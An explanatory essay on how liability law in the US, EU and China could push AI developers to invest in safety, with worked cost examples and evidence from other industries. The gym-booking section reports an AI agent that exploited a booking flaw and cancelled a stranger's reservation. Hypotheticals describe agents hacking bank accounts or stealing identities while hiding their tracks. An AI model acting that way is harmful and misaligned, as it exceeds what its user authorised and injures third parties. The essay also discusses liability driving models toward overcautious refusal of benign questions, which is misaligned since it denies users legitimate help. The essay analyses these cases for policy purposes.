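# Tort and product liability as an incentive for AI safety investment in the United States, the European Union and China

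## Liability law and what counts as safety spending

Liability law determines who pays when one person or company harms another. Much of it is tort law, which covers civil wrongs, other than breaches of contract, for which the injured person can claim compensation. Product liability is a set of special rules that make producers and sellers pay for harm from defective products. Besides compensating victims, these rules give companies that expect to pay for accidents a financial reason to prevent them. Courts and legislators in the United States, the European Union and China are now working out how the rules apply to AI developers, the companies that train AI models and then release or run them. Scholars disagree about how much liability will improve safety.

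### The gym booking

A small Australian case raises many of the questions. In August 2026 ABC News, the Australian public broadcaster, reported that a man it called only Andrew had asked his AI assistant to book his gym classes. The assistant was an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions in websites, accounts, software or machines. It ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and used Anthropic's Claude as its model. *Gym Booking Task Turns Into Real-World AI Cyberattack* (Paganini, 2026) recounts that the agent found a flaw in the booking software and used it to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was also fourth on the waitlist for a class and asked the agent whether it could help. The agent found that the software let any user cancel anyone else's reservation. It tried this on the person in first place, and the cancellation went through.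 Andrew told the agent to put the stranger back, but it could not.

The story rests largely on Andrew's own account. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* describes considerable public scepticism because he works for a company that sells AI products. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber agency, issued a warning about the case, but its notice cites the ABC report and no inquiry of its own. The allegation is still a useful example because nobody in it set out to do harm.

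If the stranger had wanted compensation, the software could not have been liable because it is not a legal person, according to Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer who spoke to ABC News. The claim would have to be against the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model, the operator of the vulnerable booking system or Andrew, and Delaney considers it unsettled in Australia which of them would be liable. Probably nobody would pay in this case, since a court would struggle to put a price on a place in a queue.

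The developer might have done several things differently. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* quotes an apology the agent produced afterwards, to the effect that it should have used a dry run instead of a live call. A developer can train a model to work that way, or to leave other people's bookings alone. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading labs usually reject this kind of behaviour. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that a human review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other users. These precautions at least take engineers' time and make the product slower and more irritating, but a developer that expected to pay for the consequences would have had more reason to take them before release.

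That reason is tiny when only a waitlist place is at stake. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung imagine the same pattern with more money at stake. A user tells a model to make money, and it does so by hacking into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. They think the developer would plausibly be liable under existing US law if it had failed to take reasonable precautions.

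### Negligence and strict liability

What would the owner of one of those bank accounts have to prove? The most general claim is negligence, or fault liability, under which a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for the US Congress, sets out four elements:

- A duty of care. A motorist owes one to pedestrians and other drivers. AI developers already owe a general duty to take reasonable care not to cause physical injury or property damage to people whom their work foreseeably puts at risk.
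- Breach of that duty. The account holder would have to show that the developer was careless, for example by releasing the model without testing how it behaves when someone gives it an open-ended goal.
- Damage of a kind the law recognises. Personal injury and property damage qualify. Courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property.
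- Causation, which has two parts. The loss would not have happened but for the breach, and the connection between them is direct enough that it is fair to make the defendant pay. A defendant usually escapes liability for harm that it could not reasonably have anticipated.

The account holder may well fail on the third element, because stolen money is a financial loss without injury or property damage. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should widen the developer's duty to cover economic and emotional injury where a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would, but this is still a proposal.

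Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it was careful, so the plaintiff does not have to prove breach. The plaintiff must still prove damage and causation. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the standard examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from blasting with dynamite. The tiger's owner owes compensation for a bite even after taking reasonable precautions. The difference from negligence matters for incentives because even a careful company has some accidents, and strict liability makes the company, rather than the victims, bear the cost of those accidents.

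### Defective products

Product liability is often described as strict, meaning that the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. According to the Congressional Research Service, the claimant generally has to prove that the defendant was a commercial seller of the product and sold it, that the product was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused an injury. One common justification is that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than the customer it injured.

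Liability then depends largely on whether the product has a "defect", meaning that it is less safe than its users are entitled to expect or the law requires. Lawyers distinguish three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a missing bolt in a car. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, such as a fuel tank that ruptures in minor collisions even though the car was built exactly as planned. In many US states, a claimant alleging a design defect must identify a reasonable alternative that would have been safer. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a foreseeable danger or how to avoid it.

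A seller is liable for a manufacturing defect, such as a missing bolt, however good its inspections were. Disputes over designs and warnings tend to depend on what a reasonable producer would have done, much as negligence cases do. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore treat product liability as a mix of strict and negligence-like standards that varies by state.

AI models don't fit these categories well. Copies of a model are normally identical, so the equivalent of a missing bolt would be something unusual, such as a corrupted file. An agent that cancels a stranger's booking is working as the developer trained it, although nobody at the company wanted that result. The American Law Institute publishes "restatements" of US law that judges often follow. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the third restatement of torts defines malfunctions as departures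 from what the manufacturer intended, on the assumption that virtually all of them begin in manufacturing. A trained model can malfunction without a manufacturing error. A claimant in the gym case would therefore probably attack the design (the agent could take irreversible actions without asking) or the warnings (the company never told users that it might interfere with other people's accounts).

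### Damages

A successful claimant usually receives compensatory damages, which aim to restore the claimant to their position before the harm. Someone who negligently causes $3,000 of damage to a house owes its owner $3,000. Compensation can also cover losses without a market price, such as pain and suffering. Punitive damages are awarded in addition to compensation, to punish or deter, and US courts reserve them for especially bad conduct. Constitutional rules and statutes may limit the amount and type of damages.

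A developer can roughly estimate compensatory damages from the size of the harm and insure against them. Punitive damages are harder to budget for because they depend on how a court will judge the developer's conduct years later, including what it knew about a risk and what it chose to do.

### What a developer can spend on

Safety investment is the money, time and forgone revenue that a developer puts into testing, safeguards and monitoring, or gives up by delaying or limiting a release. It takes several forms:

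- Pre-release testing checks whether a model can do dangerous things, such as write a computer worm, and whether it does things that its users never asked for. The cost includes a secure place to run the tests. One of the hypothetical cases in van der Merwe and colleagues is a worm that escapes from the developer's own test environment and spreads to millions of machines.
- Safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests, filters on what goes in and comes out, limits on the accounts an agent can reach, and a requirement that the user confirm any action that would be hard to undo.
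- Monitoring continues after release. Staff and software look for misuse or odd behaviour and cut it off.
- In a staged release, a small group of testers gets the model first and the public later, so that problems surface while few people are exposed. A developer can also keep the model on its own servers, where it can still withdraw or correct it, instead of publishing the files.
- Delay means holding back a finished model until the tests are done or a fault is fixed.
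- Withheld features are things a model could do and customers would pay for, such as making bank transfers unsupervised, which the developer leaves out.

A US court would look for fault in much the same areas. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, which draws on an interview with the law professor Ryan Calo, lists testing, release, monitoring and safeguards as areas where a claimant would have to show negligence.

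The total cost of safety is hard to calculate. Delay and withheld features may be the most expensive items, but their cost is a guess about lost sales. The larger difficulty is that safety work and product work overlap. An agent that does only what its user meant is safer and also sells better, so training it to behave that way could go in either budget, and a company that wants to look responsible has a motive to call it safety. Monitoring for abuse also catches people who use the service without paying. Outsiders can rarely check how companies classify this spending because, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) observes, the practices of frontier companies are often highly opaque.

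A rising safety budget is weak evidence that liability works, because it may include measures that customers would have demanded anyway. Better evidence would be a measure that the developer would not have taken without the prospect of paying damages. Specific decisions, such as withdrawing a feature after a lawsuit, are easier to interpret than total spending, although bad publicity may also have contributed to them.

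### From harm to behaviour

Liability changes what a developer does only if a series of events happens, or the developer expects it to. Someone is harmed, brings a claim, and either proves it or has a strong enough case to get a settlement. The developer pays. It and its competitors then revise their estimates of what such harm will cost them, and change what they test, build or release.

Each link between an injury and a company's safety spending can fail. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, a person whose bank login is stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved, and so never bring a claim. A claim is hard to prove when several companies contributed to the system and its inner workings are obscure, although Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can often do without the technical detail: if a self-driving car runs a red light, a judge may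 infer fault from that alone. A company that loses in court may owe more than its assets can cover. Other companies may also learn little from the case, and learn it late, because final judgments can take years or even decades and most viable claims settle before a court has ruled on what the law requires.

The arithmetic of the chain is a multiplication:

expected cost = chance of harm × chance of a claim × chance of proof × payment

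In a hypothetical case, a flaw in an AI agent has a 10% chance of causing $10 million of harm in a year, so the expected harm is $1 million. If there is a 50% chance that the victims sue, and a 50% chance that they win full compensation if they do, the developer's expected cost is only $250,000. A $400,000 safeguard that removed the flaw would be well worth it for society but would lose the developer money. Legal fees and damage to reputation narrow the gap between the developer's expected cost and the expected harm, and punitive damages may too.

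A developer can make this calculation before any accident has happened and, if it foresees the claim, buy the safeguard in advance. The case for liability as a safety measure depends on developers doing so.

### Regulation and fines

Under regulation, a legislature or agency decides in advance which precautions developers must take, and may require a licence before they release anything. A regulator can fine developers who disobey even if nobody has been hurt, and the money normally goes to the state, whereas damages follow an injury and go to the victim. For instance, the EU's AI Act lets regulators fine companies that fail to label certain AI-generated content, and no one has to show a loss.

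Advance rules require officials to know which precautions are worth taking. Liability leaves that choice to the developer, who usually understands the model better, and courts review it afterwards, one case at a time. In practice the two overlap, since US courts treat breach of a safety statute, or of the industry's own standards, as strong evidence of negligence, though complying with regulations does not usually guarantee that a company avoids liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they could have only one, chiefly because damages cannot deter harms larger than a company's resources and because harms such as election interference fit poorly into a tort claim. They still want liability to fill the gap until there are adequate rules, and to support those rules afterwards. Ramakrishnan finds advance regulation of these models so weak at present that tort law largely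 governs them by default.

In the United States, a claimant usually has to prove negligence, and whether AI software is a "product" remains contested. The European Union has extended strict product liability to software under a directive that applies from December 2026. In China, liability is based on fault by default.

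## How the prospect of damages becomes spending on precautions

Economists usually describe a company's safety decision as an attempt to keep two costs down at once: the cost of precautions and the cost of the accidents that happen anyway. If a developer spends x on precautions, p(x) is the chance of harm that remains and h is the size of the harm in money, the total cost is:

x + p(x)h

Here x includes delay and lost sales as well as the testing budget. More spending lowers p(x), but usually by less and less as the easy fixes run out. The total is lowest when one more dollar of precaution would reduce expected harm by exactly one dollar.

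Suppose a developer is about to release an agent with a flaw that could cause $500 million of harm. The developer can spend nothing, $4 million, $9 million or $20 million to address the flaw.

| Spending on precautions | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost | Developer's own cost if 30% of harms lead to payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4% | $20m | $20m | $6m |
| $4m | 2% | $10m | $14m | $7m |
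| $9m | 0.5% | $2.5m | $11.5m | $9.75m |
| $20m | 0.4% | $2m | $22m | $20.6m |

Spending $9 million is best. It costs $5 million more than the $4 million option and avoids another $7.5 million of expected harm. Spending $20 million would cost a further $11 million and avoid only another $0.5 million of expected harm, so accepting a 0.5% risk makes sense. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would choose to spend $9 million out of self-interest.

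Customers can also push a company towards safety. Hua and Spier (2024) point out that well-informed buyers will pay more for a product that malfunctions less often, so a firm can profit from safety even if it is never liable. That doesn't help a person whose bank account is emptied by somebody else's AI agent. Weil (2025) observes in *The Case for AI Liability* that people who aren't customers can't take their business elsewhere, and that without some intervention developers will spend too little on protecting them.

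### The Hand formula

Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, applied much the same reasoning to negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and Hand had to decide whether the owner was careless to leave it unattended. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L). Under what lawyers now call the Hand formula, a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution for which B is less than PL. Rhee's *A financial economic theory of punitive damages* traces the idea that wrongdoers should bear the full cost of their conduct to this opinion.

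The formula works best when applied one step at a time. If the developer stopped at $4 million, it was negligent, because spending another $5 million would have avoided $7.5 million in expected harm. If it spent $9 million, it was careful enough, because the next step would have cost more than the expected harm it avoided.

Juries rarely do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The formula is better read as a description of what a sound verdict would be.

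### Care and activity

Under a negligence rule, a developer that spends $9 million on precautions owes nothing if the harm happens anyway, so its total cost is $9 million. If it spends only $4 million, it is careless and also faces $10 million in expected damages, for a total of $14 million. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm however careful it was, so spending $9 million on precautions brings its total expected cost to $11.5 million, which is still the cheapest choice. Both rules therefore lead to the same precautions, but the victims bear the remaining $2.5 million of expected harm under negligence, while the developer bears it under strict liability.

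Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed that the choice between negligence and strict liability affects how much of a risky activity people undertake. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles endanger pedestrians even if he drives well, but hardly any judge would let a jury call the detour negligent. If he were strictly liable for accidents, he would take the long route only when the scenery was worth more to him than the added risk to other people.

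For a developer, the level of activity includes how many models it releases and how many markets it enters. Suppose that releasing the agent would bring in $10 million before safety costs. Under negligence, the developer would make a profit of $1 million, so it releases the agent. Under strict liability, it would lose $1.5 million, so it doesn't. If nobody else benefits from the agent, not releasing it is the right decision, because the release would produce $10 million of value at a cost of $11.5 million.

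### When most harms go unpaid

All of this assumes that harm leads to payment. If only 30% of harms lead to payment, because the other victims don't sue or can't prove their case, a strictly liable developer's costs fall to those in the last column of the table. Its cheapest choice is then to spend nothing on precautions, which leaves $20 million of expected harm.

In this example, strict liability leads the developer to spend the full $9 million only if more than two-thirds of harms result in payment. Under negligence, just over half is enough, because a developer that meets the standard of care owes nothing, while under strict liability the same precautions only reduce what it owes. Negligence may lose this advantage in practice, because victims must also prove carelessness, and fewer will succeed.

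One remedy is to make the developer pay more when it does pay. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only when an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. The total award should then be the harm divided by the probability of having to pay. In the example, the court would multiply $500 million by 1/0.3, or about 3.33, and award $1.67 billion, of which $1.17 billion is punitive. A 30% chance of paying $1.67 billion has the same expected cost as a certain payment of $500 million, so the developer's expected costs again match the total-cost column and it spends $9 million on precautions.

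The 30% is hard to know because a court has to guess how many similar cases never reached it. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell, 1999) also shows that dividing by the probability is not always correct, because the best amount can be lower or higher depending on how courts set penalties. Under negligence in this example, anything above 1.7 times the harm would be enough.

US law is a further obstacle. Weil (2024) acknowledges in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that courts normally award punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. Judges also dislike awards that are a high multiple of compensation. They might accept a multiple of 3.33, but a flaw that led to payment only 2% of the time would call for a multiple of 50. A larger award also adds no incentive once the company cannot pay it, and Weil has a separate proposal for that problem, involving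 punitive damages after near misses.

Managers also may not behave as the model assumes. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that liability only weakly encourages companies to deal with catastrophic risks, because managers tend not to think about such extreme losses. This is less of a worry for ordinary accidents, which companies see often enough to budget for.

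### Can it be negligent to release a model?

The law professors Gabriel Weil and Ketan Ramakrishnan disagree about which liability rule suits AI developers. Weil wants strict liability for the most advanced systems, while Ramakrishnan prefers negligence with some changes in favour of victims.

Weil's argument starts from the questions courts ask in negligence cases. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether he was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether he needed such a heavy vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects that courts in AI cases will likewise check whether the developer followed established safety practices, without asking whether it should have released the model at all.

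This matters more if established practices work poorly. Weil thinks they do, because nobody yet knows how to make highly capable models reliably safe. In his example, an AI agent steals people's identities to make money and covers its tracks. To win a negligence claim, the victims would have to identify a precaution that would have prevented this, and there may not be one. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil writes that in such cases "negligence doctrine has no purchase".

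He also thinks that negligence gives developers little reason to invent better precautions. Suppose that nobody has yet discovered the $9 million option in the table. A court would then expect at most the $4 million option, since the $20 million option costs too much for what it achieves. Under negligence, a developer that spends $4 million owes nothing for the remaining $10 million of expected harm. If its researchers found the $9 million option and courts came to require it, the developer's costs would rise by $5 million. Under strict liability, the same discovery would save it $2.5 million.

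Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be careless. He finds it more natural to describe the release of a dangerous model as too little care than as too much activity. Courts have sometimes taken that view of other risky decisions. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a passer-by hit by a ball from a cricket ground, Lord Reid said that if people could not play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

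The Hand formula can be applied to the decision to release the agent. If the agent would bring in $10 million and precautions would cost $9 million, the burden of not releasing it is the $1 million the developer would forgo. The expected harm from releasing it is $2.5 million. A court willing to apply the formula this way would find the release negligent, which would give the developer the same reason to hold back as under strict liability.

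Courts may not ask whether merely making an AI system was negligent. Ramakrishnan concedes that judges sometimes refuse to consider this question about a product, out of deference to legislatures or social norms. But he thinks society's tolerance of driving does not extend to releasing an AI system that might do something terrible. He also expects juries to be unmoved by a developer who says nobody could have predicted or prevented the harm, and suggests that a developer who admitted releasing a dangerous model anyway would risk punitive damages.

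He found no AI developer that had tried this defence. In the lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had been using ChatGPT, OpenAI instead argued that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable precautions. This is weak evidence against Weil. The early lawsuits are mostly about chatbots and vulnerable users, where claimants can point to familiar safeguards, so they don't show what happens when no known precaution would have worked. Ramakrishnan has shown that negligence law can apply to the decision to release a model. Weil may still be right that claimants will struggle to win on that ground, because they would need to persuade a court that the whole release was unjustified, using evidence largely held by the developer.

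### Benefits that developers do not capture

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes developers pay for all the harm they cause while they collect only part of the good they do. If the agent earns its developer $10 million and gives users and other people $5 million of benefits for which the developer cannot charge, the release is worth $15 million. It costs $11.5 million, including $2.5 million of expected harm, so it should go ahead. A strictly liable developer would lose $1.5 million and hold it back. A court applying the Hand formula could count everybody's benefits. Before counting the expected harm, giving up the release would cost society $6 million, which is more than the $2.5 million of harm it would avoid, so releasing the agent is not negligent.

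He expects these uncaptured benefits to be large for general-purpose models, and he worries about much smaller decisions than whether to release one. A user might ask what dose of a common medicine is safe. If the developer is liable whenever someone uses the answer to harm themselves, it has an incentive to train the model to refuse, even though most people ask for good reasons. A chatbot that helps with medical diagnosis will sometimes suggest something plausible and wrong, and a developer that had to pay every time might not offer the service. It might also sell only to businesses, because the general public includes more people in distress.

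Weil proposes subsidising the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. He regards freedom from liability as a badly targeted subsidy, and notes that Congress already spends billions of dollars on better-targeted ones. Shavell also favours combining strict liability for the harms with subsidies for the benefits. In the example, a $5 million subsidy would turn the developer's $1.5 million loss into a $3.5 million profit. Weil adds that if developers can make their systems much safer without making them much less useful, liability will mostly push them to do so.

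Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could work out the right subsidy for a technology with so many unpredictable uses. Even a generous subsidy would leave decisions about which questions a model should answer distorted. If answering a certain kind of coding question earns the developer $1 million, gives other people $3 million of benefits and causes $2 million of expected harm through misuse, the model ought to answer. But a strictly liable developer would lose $1 million by letting it answer, and would receive a general grant for AI development either way. Only a payment tied to answering those questions would help. He thinks legislatures are unlikely to create such payments and is unsure that they should, given the expertise needed to run them.

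This rejoinder seems right, but how much it matters depends on the share of a risky feature's benefits that developers fail to capture, which neither side estimates. It also depends on how well courts can weigh those benefits. Weil argues that strict liability is easier to apply because judges don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. Ramakrishnan accepts that mistakes and legal costs could make even a negligence rule too discouraging, and suggests that judges dismiss more of the doubtful claims early.

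### Abnormally dangerous activities

US courts impose strict liability on a small group of "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Under the Third Restatement of Torts, an activity qualifies if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks courts should add the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, to this group. A legislature could also impose strict liability by statute, and the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit organisation, has drafted a model bill that would do so for catastrophic harm.

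Ramakrishnan sees two obstacles to courts applying the rule. First, they have generally refused to apply it to sellers of dangerous products, as opposed to their users. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a handgun case, Oregon's Supreme Court required the danger to come from the activity itself, not from someone's misuse of a product. Second, the activity must be uncommon, which will be harder to show as more developers build models with dangerous abilities.

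A statute could remove both obstacles, but someone would still have to decide which abilities make a developer strictly liable. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own, a model that finds weaknesses in sophisticated code and a model that finds them in simple code. These models pose different levels of risk, and a court would have to judge how much risk is too much, as it does in a negligence case. Defenders also use these abilities to find and repair weaknesses. If attackers already had similar tools, publishing a powerful hacking model might prevent more harm than it caused, but a strictly liable developer would have to pay for the harm with no reduction for the attacks it helped to stop.

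Different liability rules can apply to different AI harms. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply negligence to some and product liability, strict liability or new legislation to others. Based on the arguments above, strict liability seems most attractive where outsiders bear the harm, known precautions are inadequate and the developer captures most of the benefit.

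### Competition and the launch date

A developer also chooses when to launch and keeps working on safety afterwards. Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, study this for self-driving cars, using US car market data. In their model, a single company invests in safety each year and decides when to start selling and at what price. It pays a fixed share of the damage from its cars' accidents, on top of the liability carmakers already face.

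A larger share makes the cars safer in the long run but slows progress at first. Liability costs make each car more expensive to sell, so the company launches later and sells fewer cars. With fewer cars, an investment that makes every car safer is worth less. For roughly the first eight years, the company with no extra liability has the safest technology. The company with the heaviest liability takes about 20 years to overtake it. If the share rises above 29%, the company never develops the car.

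The 29% is not a forecast, because Dawid and Muehlheusser had no data on what safety investment costs and chose values that would produce a threshold of this kind. The pattern over time and the reason for it are more useful. Even with no extra liability, the company invests in safety because customers who bear some of the accident costs will pay more for a safer car. The developer of an AI agent that mostly endangers people other than its customers would have less of this incentive.

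Under a negligence rule, by contrast, the company in the model escapes liability once its cars reach a set standard of safety, so it invests more early on to reach that standard sooner. A stricter standard still delays the launch, and it makes the cars safer in the long run only if it exceeds the level of safety the company would have reached anyway. Of the liability rules compared, negligence produces the best overall result if the court or legislature chooses the standard well.

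This model leaves out competition, but AI developers can lose customers by launching late. Suppose that the $9 million of precautions in the earlier example takes two extra months, during which $6 million of business goes to a competitor, while the $4 million option causes no delay. The safer option now costs the developer $17.5 million under strict liability and $15 million under negligence, while the quicker one costs $14 million under either rule. The developer therefore chooses the quicker option under both rules, even though every victim would receive full compensation. Much of the $6 million is not a loss to society, because the customers still get a product from the competitor.

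The Raine lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought forward the launch of the GPT-4o model to beat Google's Gemini by one day, and that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI says its testing was thorough.

Liability can ease the pressure to release early if it applies to every competitor, since rivals then have the same reason to finish their tests and a careful developer loses less by waiting, but it cannot remove that pressure. Weil accepts that races between developers are a separate problem, giving the example of a company that publishes a powerful model and so helps others catch up. If a leading lab responds by rushing out a product that injures someone, the victim might sue that lab but could not plausibly sue the company that published the model.

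## Whether liability made other industries safer

It is hard to test whether liability makes companies take more precautions, because countries rarely change their liability rules without other things changing at the same time. Researchers therefore compare places that changed their rules with neighbouring places that did not, or study laws that let some people sue but not others. Most count accidents, deaths or patents. Few measure safety budgets, so readers usually have to infer safety spending from these counts.

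Studies conflict on whether liability made other industries safer. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors recommend new scholarship, called four decades of research on whether tort law deters harmful conduct "maddeningly inconclusive".

### Doctors and hospitals

Between 2003 and 2005, five US states capped the non-economic damages (for losses such as pain and suffering) that patients could win in malpractice cases. Doctors and hospitals remained liable but had less to lose in the worst cases. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, tested whether patients became less safe as a result. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the states with new caps with the change in other states over the same years. If complications rose by a hypothetical 10% in the states with new caps and 4% elsewhere, the estimated effect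 of the caps would be an increase of six percentage points.

Zabinski and Black measured patient safety with a federal health agency's indicators, which count adverse events in hospitals, such as surgeons leaving an object inside a patient. Hospitals in the states with caps had higher rates of preventable adverse events. The working paper's abstract, which the consumer group Public Citizen reproduced, describes a general fall in patient safety, while the published version emphasizes certain non-fatal events. The main weakness is that the study covers only five states with caps, and they did not adopt them at random. If their hospitals were already getting worse for another reason, that decline would look like an effect of the caps.

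An earlier paper, *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, also studied damage caps and similar reforms, using hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008. It concludes that liability plays "at most a modest role" in raising the quality of care.

Caps only reduce the payment, so neither study shows what happens when patients have no claim at all. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied patients in that position. Active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue over care from military doctors on a base, but they can sue over care at a civilian hospital. Their dependents and military retirees can sue in both places.

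| | Military hospital | Civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty patients | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Dependents and retirees | Can sue | Can sue |

Military and civilian care differ in more than the right to sue, so simply comparing active-duty patients in the two kinds of hospital would not isolate its effect. For example, Frakes, Gruber and Justicz (2023), in *Public and Private Options in Practice*, found notably better outcomes for childbirth off base. *Defensive Medicine* therefore uses dependents and retirees to measure how much the two kinds of hospital differ for other reasons, and subtracts that from the difference for active-duty patients. The remainder should be the effect of losing the right to sue.

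The military also closed 15 of its hospitals during the period, which moved some active-duty patients to civilian hospitals, where they could sue. The appendix by Frakes and Gruber shows that after a closure, active-duty patients living nearby received about 3 to 4% more care relative to other patients. The increase coincided with the move to civilian hospitals.

The data cover 2003 to 2013 and include about 2.45 million hospital stays. According to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, both methods show that patients who could not sue received about 5% less care. They had 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients were more likely to die or to return to hospital, though they do not consider this conclusive.

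The prospect of lawsuits made doctors spend more on diagnostic tests, which are a precaution, but the extra spending had no visible effect on patients' health, perhaps partly because these patients had little to gain from it. Active-duty personnel are healthier than the general population, and fewer than one in 200 patients in the data died within 90 days. Military doctors are also more likely to be salaried, and doctors paid for each test might respond differently to the threat of lawsuits.

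Patient safety fell after damage caps, yet patients who cannot sue at all do no worse, possibly because the two studies pick up different precautions. Military hospitals also treat dependents and retirees who can sue, so they still have a reason to keep operating theatres clean and wards well staffed, which benefits active-duty patients too. The military study would therefore mostly detect changes in doctors' decisions about individual patients, such as whether to order another scan. A statewide cap also weakens the incentive for hospital-wide precautions, because it applies to every patient. An AI developer's safeguards are more like these hospital-wide precautions, because the same model usually serves all its users.

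Another possibility is that malpractice claims are a poor guide to carelessness. Black, Wagner and Zabinski (2017), in *The Association between Patient Safety Indicators and Medical Malpractice Risk*, examine a common argument for malpractice reform, that most claims are unrelated to how well the doctor or hospital performed. A doctor who believed this would have good reason to order tests that look prudent in court, and less reason to become more careful.

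### Employers and drivers

The largest estimate comes from workers' compensation, under which a US employer or its insurer pays fixed benefits for workplace injuries whether or not the employer was careless. In return, the worker usually gives up the right to sue. The system is separate from tort law but gives employers an incentive similar to that of strict liability, and far fewer claims fail for lack of proof.

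Moore and Viscusi (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, used a 1982 household survey and federal data on deaths at work to examine how the risk of death varied with the benefits available to workers. Generous benefits could make workplaces more dangerous if they led workers to take less care, but they also make insurance more expensive for employers, giving them a reason to prevent injuries. The employers' incentive appears to have been stronger, since Moore and Viscusi estimate that death rates would be over 20% higher without workers' compensation.

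That figure needs some caution because the survey covers only one year, so the estimate relies on comparing workers with different benefits who may also have differed in other ways. It also extrapolates from those comparisons to a world with no benefits, far from what the data cover.

Moore and Viscusi found that workers' compensation premiums greatly overstate the cost to employers, mainly because wages are lower where benefits are higher. Workers in effect paid for part of their own protection. AI developers may be able to pass some of their liability costs on to customers through higher prices, but they cannot do the same with strangers whom their systems harm.

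Inspections seem to have achieved less. Kniesner and Leeth reviewed the record of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, and found little evidence that it had reduced accidents. The agency had about 2,000 inspectors for 6 million work sites. An insurer can raise an employer's premium after an injury without an inspection.

Some states reduced drivers' liability for crashes, which allows a test in the opposite direction. Under no-fault car insurance, injured people claim from their own insurer, and the law limits their right to sue the driver who caused the crash. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) covers all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states adopted no-fault laws or made insurance compulsory.

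States might have changed their laws because their roads were becoming more dangerous, which would make the laws look harmful. To address this, Cohen and Dehejia used instrumental variables, a method that isolates the part of a legal change that some outside factor explains. They estimate that the reduction in liability under no-fault laws increased traffic deaths by about 6%. An NBER summary, *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, gives a figure of about 10%. The main weakness is the assumption that the outside factor affects road deaths only through the law, which nobody can fully test.

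The summary suggests that drivers may have become less careful by driving a little faster, wearing seat belts less often or buying older cars without airbags. They may also have driven more, which is the change in activity that Shavell's theory predicts.

Cohen and Dehejia also found that insurance itself led to more deaths. *On the Road Again*, a study of US states from 1982 to 2006, links higher compulsory minimums for car insurance to higher death rates. Neither road study tests why insurance would make drivers more dangerous but employers safer, but a likely reason is that employers' premiums follow their behaviour more closely. A large employer has injuries every year, so an insurer can see whether its workplaces are becoming safer and charge accordingly. Most drivers go years without a serious crash, so a careless driver may pay little more than a careful one.

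### Radiation scanners

None of these studies shows whether liability leads companies to develop safer technology. The closest evidence comes from medical scanners. In late 2009, American newspapers reported that CT scanners had exposed patients to too much radiation. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examined how manufacturers responded by comparing patents and regulatory clearances for radiation-based diagnostic devices with those for other medical devices, before and after the scandal.

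In a column for the economics site VoxEU, Galasso and Luo explain that such a scare could increase or reduce research. If hospitals buy fewer scanners, manufacturers have less reason to invest in them. But if hospitals will pay more for a safer scanner, reducing the radiation becomes more profitable. Manufacturers developed more technology to reduce the risk, so the second effect was evidently stronger. The published version of *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* also reports an increase in new products.

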